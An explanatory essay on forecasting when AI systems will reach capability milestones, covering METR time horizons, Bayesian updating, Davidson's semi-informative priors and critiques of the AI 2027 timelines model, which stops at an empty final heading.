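# Forecasting AI capability timelines: how priors and unmodelled unknowns affect confidence

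## What a timeline forecast says and what it is built from

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will first be able to do some specified thing, such as write all of a company's software or run a research programme without human help. Research groups, AI companies and individual forecasters publish timelines, and experts disagree widely about the dates. Forecasters base their estimates on test scores, company surveys, spending and the history of other technologies. Their estimates also depend heavily on what they believed beforehand and what their models leave out, neither of which the data settle.

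### Probabilities over dates

A careful timeline forecast is a probability distribution. It gives a probability for each possible date of the event, and for the event never happening. Here is an invented example.

| Period | Probability that the event happens then | Probability that it has happened by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2028 | 20% | 28% |
| 2029 | 16% | 44% |
| 2030 | 12% | 56% |
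| 2031 | 9% | 65% |
| 2032–2035 | 15% | 80% |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 90% |
| After 2045, or never | 10% | – |

The mode, or single most likely year, is 2028. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is mid-2030 if each year's probability is spread evenly over its months. The 80% interval runs from February 2028 (the 10th percentile) to the end of 2045 (the 90th).

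All of these describe the same beliefs, yet someone who hears only "2028" will form a very different impression from someone who hears only "2028 to 2045". This forecaster gives the modal year only a one in five chance of being right. The distribution is right-skewed, with an interval that reaches about two and a half years before the median and more than fifteen after it. This is normal for timelines, because the event cannot happen in the past but can always take longer. Forecasters usually quote a median rather than an average because there is no average date if the event has any probability of never happening.

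A scenario describes one possible course of events in detail, without assigning probabilities to its dates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, and many readers took the title as a prediction. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarises the group's later correction that its members had never been confident that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a loose term for AI that matches people in all areas) would arrive in 2027.

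### Milestones

"AGI" is too vague to forecast well, so the AI Futures Project forecasts narrower events. An Automated Coder (AC) exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would prefer, on its own, to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work.

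The three milestones can arrive years apart. An AI could write excellent code but have poor judgement about which experiments are worth running, which would meet the bar for AC but not for SAR. TED-AI must be good at AI research and at nearly everything else, so forecasters should rarely give it a higher probability than SAR by the same date. In November 2026 the group's forecasters all thought that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If a headline reduces those figures to "AGI in 2027", readers can't tell which milestone it refers to.

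Three forecasts for AC in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) show how much a median can leave out.

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the forecasts lie within five months of one another, the medians span a little over two years, and the late ends span forty years. These forecasters all thought AC might come very soon, and disagreed mainly about how long it could take if it did not.

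A forecast's date of issue also matters, because forecasters revise their estimates. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved the AC median forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group moved to earlier dates again in November.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Much of the evidence behind recent timelines comes from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR rates a system by its time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

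To get that number, METR assembles self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that scores the result. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them against the clock. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the suite that METR used until this autumn. It had 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts at each. METR took the geometric mean of the successful times (an average that suits quantities differing by large factors) and called it the task's length. For 29% of the tasks the timings were missing or unusable, and an expert's value stood in for them. The AI system then attempts every task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

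ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t minutes, α reflects the system's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. Requiring an 80% success rate makes the left side ln 4, about 1.39, and shortens the same system's horizon to roughly 26 minutes.

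People often misread these figures. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone. Agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks step by step with tools, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a system with a two-hour horizon does not have even odds on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and a professional who already knew the code would often be quicker.

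The horizon estimates are rough, especially the longest ones. When METR (2026) enlarged its task suite in January, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Only 5 of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis without treating the human times as exact. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic timing error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Timing errors therefore create less uncertainty about the speed of the trend than about any particular system's horizon.

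By May 2026 METR was warning that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, who wrote the update, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that some still follow an exponential trend, but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. METR had calculated in January that the time horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

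All of this concerns METR's kind of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This is consistent with a horizon of many hours on METR's suite, because the tasks and the way of estimating their length both differ. A forecaster has to decide which measure is relevant to the milestone in question.

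The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) into one scale. Like METR's method, it draws on item-response theory, a branch of statistics that uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. Nguyen and Fithian describe a trade-off between the two methods. METR measures ability in human working time, which anyone can understand. The ECI can combine many tests because its scale isn't tied to anything outside them, but its scores have no natural unit.

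When Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, compared six models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% time horizon among the models METR had tested. This helps interpret a gap in scores, but it is a correlation over past models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do, so five points near the top may not mean what five points meant lower down. High scores also don't establish how useful a model is at work. Hong gave all six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

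### Bayes' rule

When a new score comes out, a forecast should move, and Bayes' rule gives the amount. In its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster holds before considering a given body of evidence, and the posterior is the set held afterwards. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true. The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by its rival's.

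Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that AI progress has recently sped up. A new model then passes a demanding test. The chance of a pass was 60% if progress had sped up and 20% if it had not, so the likelihood ratio is 3 and the forecaster's odds rise to 3 to 3, or 50%. A colleague who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, accepts the same likelihoods and ends at 3 to 9, or 25%. Because they agree on how much the result should shift the odds, the remaining gap comes entirely from their priors.

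Three more independent results of the same strength would narrow the gap between the two, bringing them to about 96% and 90%. But results in AI are often not independent. One model's scores on ten similar benchmarks, for example, amount to far fewer than ten separate pieces of evidence.

Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses the forecaster has listed. Suppose there are two, and a result had a 3% chance under one and a 1% chance under the other. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the forecaster updates as much as for any other result with that ratio. But the result was unlikely under both hypotheses, which is a reason to suspect that the right explanation is not on the list.

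### Models and what they leave out

Forecasters usually go beyond two hypotheses and build a model that turns measured quantities into a date. Lifland and colleagues' simple model for AC uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the model tracks the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 at AC. With these inputs, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings. At 5 months each, that is about 21 months, so the model forecasts AC in May 2028.

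Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the values of a model's inputs. Nobody knows the current uplift well. One METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR believed was too low, while Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4. With the other two inputs unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 puts AC in May 2029, and a starting uplift of 4 puts it in September 2027. A forecaster can account for this uncertainty by running the model many times with different plausible inputs and reporting the spread of dates.

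Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has the right form and includes the right factors. For example, the excess uplift might not grow exponentially. The group's older model extrapolated time horizons instead, and its makers came to doubt that any finite horizon corresponds to AC. People also disagree about whether the horizon trend is superexponential, with each doubling quicker than the last. Varying the inputs doesn't address structural uncertainty, because every run keeps the same form. Lifland and colleagues therefore used three versions of their model, based on horizons, uplift and company revenue, and each forecaster weighted them. The three versions gave quite similar dates. This is somewhat encouraging, as they say, but the versions could agree and still all leave out the same factor.

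An unmodelled unknown is a factor that affects the outcome but is missing from the forecaster's model, whether or not the forecaster suspects it exists. An undisclosed training method at one company is an example. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found most informative, saying it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. An outsider who extrapolates from public test scores has no variable for the factors that were redacted.

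Many forecasters publish both their model's output and an all-things-considered forecast, meaning their final probabilities after adjusting for what the model omits. In August, Kokotajlo's all-things-considered median for AC was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple model's date. The adjustment is a judgement that readers can question separately from the model's arithmetic.

Even an all-things-considered forecast can be conditional. The August forecasts applied only if AI development went as fast as is technically feasible. They did not account for a government-ordered pause or an agreement between companies to slow down. Anyone who wants the unconditional probability of AC by a given date therefore has to estimate how likely such a slowdown is and how long it would last.

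## Priors about the date: Laplace's rule and the choice of reference class

Bayes' rule needs a prior. One way to get a prior for the date of AGI is to set aside everything known about AI systems, except that none of them is AGI yet. AGI here means software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth conference that launched AI as a field. Since then, this person has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what they should believe about the date.

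### Laplace's rule of succession

The simplest answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen on each of the N days so far. He assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance p of rising each day, and that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the outset. After N sunrises, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Using the observed frequency instead would give a probability of 100%, which is far too confident after only three sunrises.

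For AGI, each year of research is a trial, and every trial so far has failed. If p is the yearly chance of success, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Bayes' rule therefore shifts belief towards low values of p, and the new average of p is the probability that the next year succeeds:

P(success next | n failures) = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The result is the fraction of successes after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real trials.

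By the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021. The chance of no AGI in the sixteen years to the end of 2036 is the product of the yearly chances of failure, 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Most terms cancel, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by then is about 20%.

The rule behind that number gives absurd results for the early years, even though the number looks sensible. With n = 0, it gives a probability of 1/2, so by this rule the Dartmouth researchers should have expected even odds of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. The ten-year figure also depends on the arbitrary choice of trial length. It falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if a trial lasts a month.

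The choice of unit hardly matters by 2020, because monthly trials also give about a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, but the rule's initial optimism still matters. Under Laplace's rule, the failures so far are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, whereas a sensible person would have had doubts before anyone tried. Davidson finds the same mistake in the everyday rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. By that rule, a month-old building would probably last about another month, but most buildings last far longer.

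### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept Laplace's method and made its hidden assumptions adjustable. There are four inputs:

- the first-trial probability, f, which is the chance of success on the first attempt, before any failures;
- the number of virtual successes, v, which controls how fast failures lower that chance;
- the regime start-time, the date from which failures count;
- the trial definition, which might be a year of calendar time or some amount of research.

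Laplace's version has f = 1/2, v = 1, a start in 1956 and one trial per year. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior when common sense and comparisons with other technologies guide the inputs. It already takes the failures into account, but it is still a prior because it leaves out evidence about what AI systems can do.

Mathematically, the flat distribution over p becomes a beta distribution, with density proportional to p^(v−1) × (1 − p)^(v/f−v−1). Each failure multiplies this by another (1 − p). After n failures the average of p is

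P(success next | n failures) = v/(v/f + n)

For example, suppose f is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With v = 1, the yearly chance falls to 1/150. With v = 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which seems an overreaction, since fifty failures are not very surprising if you gave each year a 1% chance. With v = 10, it falls only to 1/105. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

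Setting v = 1 also makes the algebra easy. The yearly chances of failure cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of no success in the next m trials is

(1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. With n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives a probability of 363/379, about 95.8%, that AGI does not arrive by 2036, and so a 4.2% chance that it does. With v = 1, the median number of trials to success is 1/f − 1, so this f implies that in 1956 AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years.

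The start date matters less than one might expect. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy computing power comparable to a brain's, raises the forecast from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since ancient times, cuts it to 0.2%, but only if a year in the Bronze Age counts as much as a year in the age of computers. Davidson weighted the earlier years by their technological progress, so that the whole period before 1956 counted as 139 modern years, and got 3.1%.

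### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort when a field is growing fast, so Davidson also defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. To choose f for these trials, he assumed that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research, should get the same forecast as it would with calendar-year trials. AI research was growing faster, at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers.

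At that rate, each calendar year of AI research contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a year in a typical field. The 64 years of failure count as about 159 ordinary years, and the 16 years to come count as about 40. The formula then gives a probability of 458/498 that AGI does not arrive by 2036, which leaves an 8% chance that it does. The extra past failures lower the forecast a little, but the extra future trials raise it by more.

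The third definition counts each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI training run to date. Forecasts under this definition depend on future spending, and Davidson considered scenarios in which the largest run by 2036 costs between $100 million and $100 billion. He combined several ways of setting f, some based on biological anchors, which are estimates of the computation done by brains or by evolution.

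| Trial definition | Low f, cautious growth | Central | High f, fast growth | High f, fast growth, late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

These are chances of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020. The central forecast nearly quadruples from the first row to the last, although every row uses the same evidence about AGI, namely that it has not been built.

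### A prior over priors

Davidson spread probability over several sets of inputs using a hyperprior, which is a probability distribution over update rules. Each rule starts with a weight, which changes according to how probable the rule made the observed failures.

Suppose you begin with equal weight on f = 1/10 and f = 1/100, using calendar years. The chance of 64 failures in a row was 12% under the first value and 61% under the second, so their weights become 17% and 83%. The combined forecast for 2036 is then 10%, compared with 13% if the weights had stayed equal.

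Keeping the weights fixed leads to contradictions. In Davidson's example, Alex is unsure whether a button has a 50% chance of making a sound on each press or never makes one. Alex gives each possibility a weight of one half and never revises the weights. Every press then has a 25% chance of making a sound, and the chance of hearing at least one in three presses is 58%. But Alex also believes there is a 50% chance that the button will never make a sound, which leaves at most a 50% chance of hearing one in any number of presses.

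The same method can handle the possibility that AGI is impossible. If impossibility starts with a weight of 20% and the other 80% goes to f = 1/300, the weight on impossibility rises only to 23% by 2020, and the forecast falls from 4.2% to 3.2%. If the other 80% goes to f = 1/10 instead, the weight on impossibility rises to 67%. Davidson considers that increase implausibly large and a strong reason to keep f below 1/20.

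In the central case, the hyperprior initially assigns 30% to each of the three trial definitions and 10% to AGI being impossible, which gives a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Pessimistic inputs give 1% by 2036, and optimistic ones give 18%. Davidson acknowledges choosing the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% shows how far reasonable judgements might differ and is not a statistical confidence interval.

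### The calculation from the end of 2026

Six more years have passed since then. If AGI does not arrive by the end of 2026, n will then be 70, and 10 calendar-year trials will remain through the end of 2036. With f = 1/300, the chance of no AGI in those 10 years is 369/379, so the chance of AGI is 2.6%. The table below compares four values of f, all with v = 1. Its last column gives the chance, as judged in 1956, of seventy years without AGI.

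| First-trial probability | AGI by the end of 2036 | Seventy years without AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 59% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 81% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 93% |

The highest forecast is thirteen times the lowest, and the only difference between them is a judgement about how hard AGI looked before anyone had tried to build it. The seventy failures are evidence against Laplace's value, since they were about forty times as probable under f = 1/100. But they barely help to choose between 1/100 and 1/1000, because they were only 1.6 times as probable under 1/1000 as under 1/100. Researchers would have to keep failing until about 2238 for that ratio to reach 3, so narrowing the range sooner requires some other kind of evidence.

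This also supports one of Davidson's more surprising conclusions, that the failure to build AGI so far is only weak evidence that it is unlikely soon. Someone who started with f = 1/300 would have given AGI a 5.1% chance in the first sixteen years of research. After 64 years of failure, they would give it a 4.2% chance in the next sixteen. For someone who started at 1/1000, the figure falls from 1.6% to 1.5%. The forecast changes much only for someone who started out optimistic. Under Laplace's rule, it falls from 94% to 20%.

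Decades without AGI are not enough on their own to justify putting the chance of AGI by 2036 at 1%. Within this framework, a person who gives that estimate must also have thought in 1956 that AGI would probably take many centuries. They could have other grounds for doubt, such as a specific weakness of current systems, but then their argument rests on that weakness rather than on how long people have been trying.

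### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Much depends on f, and an estimate of f based on how often similar projects have succeeded varies with which projects count as similar. AGI is an ambitious technology, a research problem and a potential upheaval in how people work, and each of these groups has its own rate of success. The facts about AGI don't determine which group to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference-class problem. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the framework, counts the reference classes among the framework's most important parts and notes that the choice makes a very big difference to the conclusions.

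Davidson used four reference classes. The last column of the table gives the forecast from the end of 2026 for each value of f, again with calendar years and v = 1.

| Reference class | Implied f | AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | At least 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
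| High-impact technologies that research fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 5.6%, or below 2.6% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson finds the reference class in the top row the most informative. Research fields have a strong record of reaching ambitious goals, and he lists eleven examples that took a median of 75 years. Most relevant experts think AGI is possible in principle, and well-funded organisations are trying to build it, so it would be odd to give the field almost no chance of succeeding within a century. The cautious estimate of 1/300 corresponds to a 25% chance in the first hundred years. It is lower than the examples alone would suggest because a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed.

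The class of technologies under development in 2020 provides a check on the method, because giving a high f to every ambitious project would predict implausibly many world-changing inventions. Davidson supposed that researchers were working on ten such technologies and that, on average, fewer than 0.5 of them would arrive in a decade. For the technologies that transformed society, he assumed that there had been two in all of history and that AGI was less likely to arrive in a given year than some such transformation was to occur. The conjectures have the best data, since the research group AI Impacts had measured how long they took to resolve, but Davidson gave them the least weight because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

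Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak, and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. His reviewers proposed other classes, including hard business problems, the time from Babbage's designs for a computer to Turing's, and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. He did not work out the values of f that these classes would imply. Even the ancient ambitions leave much room for choice, because people have flown to the moon but have not achieved immortality.

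Using several classes protects against a single bad comparison, but someone still has to choose and weight them. Most of the spread in the top row comes from one class, whose forecast ranges from 0.3% to 7.8% depending on how far the history of successful fields applies to AI. A forecaster can also count the failures twice. The first-trial probability, f, should reflect how likely AGI looked in 1956, but anyone choosing it now knows that the next seventy years brought no AGI. If that knowledge leads them to choose a lower f, and they then update on the same seventy years, the forecast will be too low.

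### Is inventing something like drawing a lottery ticket?

The framework assumes that every trial has the same chance of success, which is plainly false of most inventions. A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the version of the guide posted on the forum LessWrong, called the model worthless for this reason. The commenter argued that early attempts at an invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes almost inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. On this view, it makes no sense to speak of a clear-cut "first trial" or to give it a probability that governs all the later ones.

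Another commenter answered with Thomas Edison's search for a light-bulb filament. Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials, and any of them might have worked, just as any lottery ticket might win. The critic replied that Edison started late in the bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric bulb even with centuries of trying, whereas dozens of working designs already existed by Edison's time. The critic has the stronger case historically. A constant chance of success may describe a search through candidates at one stage of a technology, but it poorly describes the whole path from first idea to finished product.

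Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but argues that it has little effect on the forecast. One remedy is to start counting later, from a date when success had become possible. Another is to require several separate achievements, each with its own prior, so that the chance of completing them all starts low and rises. He kept the chance of AGI in the first hundred years at 25%, as in the central case, and recalculated the forecast for 2036 from the end of 2020. The result was 4.2% with one achievement, 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred.

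His most general defence is in the report's Appendix 12, which drops the talk of trials and looks directly at the probability that the framework gives each year. As judged in 1956, with v = 1, the probability that AGI first arrives in year n is

P(n) = β/[(β + n − 1)(β + n)], where β = 1/f − 1

This curve falls slowly at first and has a long tail. Davidson argues that other reasonable curves would change the forecast for 2036 by less than a factor of two, provided the assumptions about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure stayed the same. For f = 1/300, a curve that doesn't fall at all gives 5.3% instead of 4.2%. He admits that the argument is not conclusive. It doesn't cover a curve that singles out the years from 2020 to 2036 as especially likely or unlikely, though nobody in 1956 had grounds for drawing such a curve.

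In *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson worried that the framework leaves out too many important details. If the true distribution is concentrated around some date, and the model's curve declines from the start, the two will differ most at their early ends. Hanson would therefore trust such a model more for a median than for a low percentile. But the framework's estimate of 8% by 2036 is a low percentile of a distribution whose median falls after 2100. Davidson's factor of two is a fair answer for someone with no idea when that date is, but it doesn't help someone who has reason to think it is close.

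Other academic reviewers worried about summarising the result in one number. Two thought the inputs were too vague to support a figure like the 7.3% in an earlier draft, and suggested a wider range or no exact probability at all. Another pointed out that we would give heads a 50% probability both for a coin known to be fair and for one whose bias is completely unknown, though we are much less sure about the second. Averaging many priors into one loses that distinction. The same reviewer expected that ten clever people in a room would soon think of relevant factors the report had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research. Davidson agreed that it probably had missed some, and described the result as one perspective on the date, not a full analysis. That is a reasonable way to use it, but the 8% should not be anyone's final forecast.

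### When evidence of progress outweighs the prior

The framework's largest omission is that it deliberately ignores what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, since the best systems of the time were far from AGI. When he ruled out AGI until after 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8.0% to 4.6%.

In 2026 the same omission probably makes the forecasts too low. With calendar-year trials and f = 1/300, the chance of AGI within sixteen years was 4.22% at the end of 2020 and will be 4.16% at the end of 2026. The only new input to the calculation is six more years without AGI, even though AI agents have learned since 2020 to complete software tasks that take skilled people many hours.

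Davidson says that such a prior isn't worth forming when much better evidence is available. Using one to predict the release of the next iPhone would be foolish once Apple has announced the date. The same goes for goals with a reliable measure of progress, such as a target number of transistors on a chip, and goals with obvious precursors, such as a large settlement on Mars. AGI is only partly like these cases. Measures like METR's time horizon show steady and rapid progress, but nobody knows what score would amount to AGI.

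Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence has to be. The table updates the four priors from the end of 2026, for different likelihood ratios in favour of AGI by the end of 2036:

| Likelihood ratio | f = 1/2 | f = 1/100 | f = 1/300 | f = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no evidence) | 12% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 37% | 21% | 9% |
| 100 | 93% | 86% | 73% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 96% | 90% |

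With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, the prior hardly matters, because every forecast ends at 90% or above. But a ratio of 10 makes the prior matter more, at least in percentage points, by widening the gap between the forecasts from 11 points to 49.

The evidence also has to be stronger if the question is about a particular year. For example, the AI Futures Project gives a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI, which is close to Davidson's AGI, before 2028. The calendar-year prior with f = 1/300 gives a 1 in 370 chance of AGI in 2027. Raising that to 35% takes a likelihood ratio of about 200, and raising it to 65% takes one of nearly 700.

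The impressiveness of today's systems isn't enough to justify a ratio that large. Suppose their abilities proved that AGI would arrive within ten years but gave no evidence about which year. Under this prior, 2027 would still have only about a 10% chance, because the other nine years are almost as likely. To reach 35% or more, a forecaster needs evidence that AGI is more likely in 2027 than in, say, 2032, which requires knowing how fast AI is improving and how far it still has to go. Forecasters have to extrapolate trends to estimate this, and their choice of which trend to extend, and how far, also depends on priors.

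## Priors about the shape of progress: which curve to extend and where to stop

An extrapolation depends on a prior over the kind of curve and a prior over the point on it that counts as arrival. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Forecasters who accept both figures can still predict arrival dates that are years apart.

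### From 27 hours to a working year

Going from a horizon of 27 hours to a target of one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes log₂(2,000/27) ≈ 6.2 doublings. If growth is exponential, each doubling takes 3.6 months and the horizon reaches the target in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

Now suppose that growth is superexponential and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months. The time for n doublings is then

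3.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 36 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

With n = 6.2, this gives about 17 months. The total cannot exceed 36 months for any n, so on this curve the horizon passes every finite length by November 2029.

Progress could also slow down. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizable share of spending on computing power. Tenfold a year equals a doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure does not yet show that slowdown. The table still includes a slowdown scenario, in which the current pace lasts one more year and the doubling time then returns to seven months, METR's older estimate.

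| Target | Doublings needed | Slowdown after a year | Exponential | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 2.6 | 9 months | 9 months | 9 months |
| One working year | 6.2 | 32 months | 22 months | 17 months |
| 10 working years | 9.5 | 55 months | 34 months | 23 months |
| 100 working years | 12.9 | 79 months | 46 months | 27 months |

A forecaster whose target is one working month can ignore the shape of the curve, but at 100 working years the shape shifts the date by more than four years. The 10% reduction is also a guess. With a 5% reduction, the horizon would pass every finite length within 72 months, and with 15% it would do so within 24. thezvi remarked in *Quickly, There's No Time*, about the forecasts of November 2026, that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

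### The timelines model behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project faced these choices when it published a timelines model alongside its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder (SC), an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. SC is a more demanding milestone than AC, which the group adopted later.

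The simpler of the model's two versions extended METR's trend at an 80% success rate, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave a 45% weight to superexponential growth (each doubling takes 10% less time than the last), a similar weight to exponential growth, and about 10% to growth slower than exponential. They disagreed about what horizon would amount to SC. Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would be enough, while Lifland required ten years to allow for the ways METR's tasks differ from real work.

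The forecasters also assumed for every curve that AI would speed up AI research on the way to SC. Even the "exponential" curve therefore bent upwards in calendar time. It was exponential only in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal went through the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and objected to nearly every part of it. titotal criticized the weight on the superexponential curve. Infinitely many curves are superexponential, and titotal estimated that the forecasters had given roughly 40% of their probability to a particular one that always reaches infinity. They had also allowed no uncertainty in the 10% reduction, although it was one of the most influential inputs.

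The curve's insensitivity to its starting horizon looked even stranger. The curve reaches infinity after T₀/α months, where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. The starting horizon does not appear in this formula. The forecasters' inputs give 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, before any speed-up from AI research. When a Reddit user lowered the start from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for SC was still the middle of 2026, though its median was 2035. If the worked example above starts from 27 nanoseconds instead of 27 hours, the superexponential curve still reaches a horizon of one working year in just under 36 months, while the exponential takes more than 14 years.

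The forecasters replied that anyone who lowers the horizon should also lengthen the doubling time. If doublings get faster as AI becomes more capable, they must be slower for a less capable AI. In the worked example, a horizon of 27 minutes would go with a doubling time of about 6.7 months instead of 3.6, and the horizon would then become infinite in 67 months instead of 36.

That explains the nanosecond puzzle, but the date still depends heavily on T₀. The forecasters' 80% interval for T₀ was 2.5 to 9 months. With a 10% reduction, the ends of that interval put the point of infinity 25 and 90 months away. Lifland's next version of the model at least let the reduction vary.

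### Running the model backwards

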